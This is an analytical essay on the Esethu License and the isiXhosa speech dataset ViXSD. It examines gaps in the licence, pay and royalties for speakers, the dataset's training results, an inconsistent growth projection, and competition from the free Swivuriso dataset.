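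A university in Germany may train a transcription model on ViXSD for research and publish it. If a German company then puts the model into a product, its obligations depend on whether the model counts as an adaptation of the dataset, which is legally unsettled. If it does, the university had to release the model on the same non-commercial terms, and the company needs permission. If it does not, the company may have no obligations, because it never used the recordings themselves. Creative Commons licences also impose no conditions where copyright law already allows a use without permission, and Japan, for example, allows a good deal of AI training in this way.

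This is probably the most serious gap of the four, because academics routinely publish the models they train, and Lelapa AI has done so too. Rajab and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Meta's MMS model on ViXSD and released them "for public use", without explaining whether a foreign company would have to pay to use them commercially. Lelapa AI faced the reverse problem with InkubaLM, which it trained on other people's open datasets, because it had to respect their terms when it republished the text. A clause that explicitly covers models, like Papa Reo's, would at least make the licensor's intention clear.

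Anyone may give a copy of ViXSD to someone else for non-commercial use. The commercial half of the licence is not share-alike, and the published extracts contain no rule on whether, for example, a Ghanaian company with free commercial access could resell the recordings to a client in London. The full agreement may well have one. Way With Words' *SCDS Licence* (2022), which covers the company's ordinary datasets, forbids customers to distribute, sell or sub-license them. Nwulite Obodo requires users in developing countries to keep the data within such countries, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi that helped to draft it.

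It is less clear what should happen if the Ghanaian company sells the London client a transcription service but keeps the recordings to itself. A ban on such sales would stop African firms from exporting what they build, and Lelapa AI itself wants to expand beyond Africa. Without a ban, foreign companies could avoid the fee by buying from an African supplier, though the supplier would at least earn something. A takeover is harder still, because it is unclear from the extracts whether an American company that bought the Ghanaian one would inherit its free access. The co-owners can terminate the agreement for a breach, but by then the buyer may already have a trained model.

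## Paying contributors and reinvesting licence fees

The Esethu License gives isiXhosa speakers little control over their recordings, but they could still benefit from it in other ways. For example, the project could pay the invented woman in Mthatha once for the time she spends reading a magazine article aloud. It could pay her a royalty, a share of the fee each time a company licenses the recording. It could spend the fees on new recordings, paying whoever does that work, perhaps her neighbour. Or she might receive no money but be able to use her bank's phone line in isiXhosa.

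Esethu includes the one-off payment and a promise of the new work, but no royalty for speakers. It makes better technology a little more likely, because African companies can use the data without a fee.

### Pay, royalties and reinvestment

Rajab and colleagues report that the people who recorded ViXSD received "a fair market rate", but they give no amount. Their February 2025 preprint had called it "a fair rate". The new wording is not obviously an improvement, because a project can easily replace any one speaker, so the market rate for an hour of isiXhosa speech may well be low. Other projects are no more open about pay. Marivate and colleagues mention that payments for Swivuriso differed by language, and The Conversation refers to "fair compensation" across African Next Voices, but neither gives a figure.

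The payments for ViXSD were probably small. Eight people produced ten hours of finished audio, an average of an hour and a quarter each. With retakes and sending in the files, each person perhaps did a day or two of work.

A royalty would last longer, but each contributor's share shrinks quickly as a dataset grows. If a foreign company paid $10,000 for a licence, an equal split would give ViXSD's eight speakers $1,250 each. The 485 isiXhosa speakers in Swivuriso would get about $21 each, before the cost of finding them and sending the money. The project would also have to keep everyone's name and bank details for years, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of anonymity.

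Clause 5.1 of Esethu's commercial agreement sends licence fees to Party A, probably Way With Words, and clause 5.2 reserves them "solely" for new African language datasets. Rajab and colleagues answer "Yes" under royalties in their comparison of licences, but they mean the fees that companies pay to the data partner.

Clause 5.2 stops the parties from keeping the fees as profit, but the published extracts do not define "proceeds" or limit what Party A may charge for its own work. If Way With Words is Party A, it receives the fees and also handles the recruiting, checking and project management, so the share that reaches speakers and transcribers depends on what it charges for this work. Publishing a rate per recorded hour would remove much of the doubt about that share.

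The fees also have to buy data. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, proposes either royalties that treat contributions as paid labour or compulsory reinvestment in community-led language revitalisation. Esethu is closer to the second, but its clause is narrower because the fees cannot pay for other things isiXhosa speakers might prefer, such as children's books or evening classes.

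According to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Melissa Omino, who helped design Nwulite Obodo, told a workshop that communities should decide what benefits they want. She said they often prefer lasting, community-based returns to money. More data in isiXhosa might be such a return, but Esethu's designers chose it in advance.

Moiloa's own remarks leave the choice open. When she asked in 2023 how to "fairly reimburse" communities, she seemed to have in mind people who had already given their data. Esethu pays those people once, and any later fees go to whoever makes the next dataset. In March 2025, iAfrikan summarised her case for "ethical data commercialization", but the phrase is the outlet's, and the summary does not explain what would make a sale ethical. In the 2026 podcast with Sulaiman, Moiloa was most hopeful that AI could bring products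 and services to more people at lower cost, as long as it is not reserved for an elite or captured by monopolies. Speakers could benefit in this way even if no one paid a licence fee.

### ViXSD as a test case

Rajab and colleagues recruited ViXSD's speakers through existing networks of recording and transcription contractors and through an expression-of-interest form. They chose four men and four women, most in their thirties. Five lived in the Eastern Cape and three in the Western Cape, and all eight had a qualification beyond secondary school. The first payments therefore probably did not go to the isiXhosa speakers who most needed the work.

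The team cut articles from the government magazine Vuk'uzenzele into passages of 90 to 120 words and sent them to speakers as PDFs. The speakers recorded the passages on their own equipment, sometimes with children or animals in the background. One used a phone and the rest used laptops, some with headsets. Each speaker first sent a sample and got feedback on noise, fluency and pace. Some read numbers in English, so the team asked them to use isiXhosa. Speakers could redo a passage they had misread. Software then compared the audio with the text, and staff checked the recordings it flagged. The dataset has 395 recordings and about 39,000 words.

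To check whether the data was useful for training, the researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's MMS speech model on just under eight hours of recordings from four of the speakers. They tested it on about 40 minutes of speech from two others. In the best of three runs, the word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. That is a drop of 4.6 percentage points, or about 13% fewer errors, though the researchers call it a 4.6% improvement. The test contained roughly 2,600 words, so the model made about 120 fewer mistakes. The runs differed in how many times the model went through the training data, and the other two had error rates of 33.5% and 32.1%.

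The 31% word error rate makes the isiXhosa results look worse than they are, because one wrong letter makes an entire long word count as an error. The character error rate was only 5.2%, down from 6.6%.

The recordings are clearly usable. The size of the improvement is less certain, because there were only two test speakers and they read from the same magazine as the others. A bank that wants to transcribe phone calls would learn little from this experiment. The experiment also doesn't test the economic model, since ten hours of speech from volunteers would have improved MMS just as much.

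### The growth projection

Rajab and colleagues support the economic model with a first-year projection. Monthly fee income starts at 1% of what the original dataset cost to make and rises by 20% each quarter, and all of it goes into new recordings. On this projection, the dataset grows from 10 hours to 893 in twelve months. It reaches 100 speakers in April, when there is enough money for one full-time transcriber, then 300 speakers and two transcribers in July, and ends with 700 speakers and four transcribers.

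The published inputs do not lead to that result. As a share of the original cost, the income for the whole year is

$$3 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728)\% = 16.1\%$$

If a new hour costs as much as an old one, 16.1% of the cost of ten hours would buy about 1.6 more, bringing the dataset to about 11.6 hours by the end of the year.

The authors may have meant something slightly different or left out an assumption, but the obvious candidates do not close the gap:

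| Assumption | Hours after one year |
|---|---|
| Inputs as published, constant cost per hour | 11.6 |
| Income also rises in step with the size of the dataset | 11.7 |
| Income rises 20% a month instead of 20% a quarter | 14.0 |
| Monthly income starts at 100% of the original cost instead of 1% | 171 |
| Published projection | 893 |

New recordings could well be cheaper than the first ones, whose cost may have included legal work and designing the process. But to reach 893 hours on the published income, each new hour would have to cost about 550 times less, and somebody would still have to read the text, check the recording and correct the transcript. Adam Kossowski, the chief executive of Way With Words, told the newsletter reamby, in *Adam Kossowski on the Foundations of African Language AI*, that a dataset that is cheap to collect can be expensive to fix, because a rushed project may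 have to record and label its material again.

The hiring plan does not fit the income either. If the year begins in January, the income in April is 1.2% of the original cost of ViXSD, which contains ten hours of read speech. To cover one transcriber's monthly pay, before anything went to the speakers, ViXSD must have cost at least 83 months' pay, or almost seven years of full-time work.

The number of hours does fit the number of speakers, since ViXSD's speakers averaged an hour and a quarter each and 700 people at that rate would record 875 hours. The figure may have come from a recruitment target rather than from what the fees could pay for, though this is a guess. The paper also describes the growth as "approximately 50-fold", but 893 hours is 89 times the starting point.

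A large grant or much higher sales could make up the difference, but monthly income would have to start at about five and a half times the cost of the entire original dataset. Without extra money of this kind, the projection is not evidence that the scheme can support itself. With the published inputs, the dataset would take nearly three years to double, even if income kept rising by 20% every quarter. At that pace, reinvestment might still be useful as a supplement to grants.

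### Uptake since 2025

When the framework launched in February 2025, ITWeb's *Lelapa AI intros framework prioritising African languages* (2025) quoted Jenalea Rajab, Lelapa AI's research lead, as saying that "revenue from non-African companies funds local data creation". Lelapa AI used similar wording in its own announcement that April. Both described how the licence is supposed to work, and neither named a company that had paid.

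By late 2026, there was no public evidence of a paying licensee, fee income, a second Esethu dataset, or an outside organisation using the licence for its own data. This is weak evidence of failure. Companies often keep licence deals confidential, and the published extracts do not require the data partner to report its income. African companies do not pay, so the dataset could be popular across the continent and still earn nothing. The scheme was also less than two years old, and *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), which cites Esethu among several such frameworks, notes that they take significant time and trust-building to put into practice.

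If Way With Words is the data partner, inexperience is unlikely to explain any lack of sales. The company's *WWW Dataset Licence 2022* (2022) shows that it was already offering datasets for a fee before Esethu existed.

The limited public evidence suggests modest interest. Lelapa AI's page for ViXSD has shown as few as 18 downloads in a month. The growth plans that Mzekandaba reported in September 2026 involved voice generation and new languages, which Lelapa AI can sell directly.

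Researchers have taken more notice of the Esethu License. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) lists it with Nwulite Obodo and the Kaitiakitanga licences as attempts by communities in the global south to deter extraction. That description is generous to Esethu, which gives isiXhosa speakers little say. *Mafoko*, by South African researchers working on similar problems, came out six months after the Esethu preprint but uses Nwulite Obodo.

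### Who would pay for isiXhosa speech?

A foreign company can get isiXhosa speech without paying anyone, though some free sources contain a negligible amount. The isiXhosa recordings in Common Voice (2026), a collection of donated speech, total 2.11 megabytes, probably a few minutes of audio.

Swivuriso is a much more serious competitor, with about 50 times as much isiXhosa as ViXSD and no charge for commercial use. Marivate and colleagues include about 37 hours of isiXhosa training data on finance and another 37 on telecommunications, the two industries Lelapa AI mostly sells to. They also took some of their scripts from Vuk'uzenzele, the magazine ViXSD is based on.

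Swivuriso also contains spontaneous speech, while everything in ViXSD is read aloud, and this difference probably matters to buyers. Marivate and colleagues trained one Whisper model on Swivuriso and another on NCHLT, an older collection of read speech, using seven South African languages. The NCHLT model had an error rate of 14% on NCHLT recordings but 71% on Swivuriso recordings. The Swivuriso model had error rates of 24% on Swivuriso and 29% on NCHLT. They did not test ViXSD, but it is also read speech and has far fewer speakers, so a buyer should expect a similar weakness. Kossowski told reamby that a dataset can pass the basic checks and still be too narrow or too artificial to be especially valuable.

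Marivate co-wrote the Esethu paper and helped to create this competitor, as did Dale Dunbar and Graham Morrissey of Way With Words. The Swivuriso team used donated money to pay its 485 isiXhosa speakers, not far short of the 700 in the Esethu projection. Outside funders have therefore already provided much of the paid work that licence fees were meant to fund, and have lowered the price that anyone can charge for ordinary isiXhosa speech.

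A company might still pay for ViXSD to support the scheme, or because it values the unusually detailed notes on where each speaker was born, grew up and lives. But it is unlikely to pay much for ten hours of speech. Companies are more likely to pay for recordings that no grant has covered, such as phone calls that mix isiXhosa with English, children's speech, or one of the many African languages with no large open collection. Those recordings would have to be funded before they could be licensed. ViXSD's fees are unlikely to be enough, so the money would probably have to come from a grant or from a customer willing to pay in advance.
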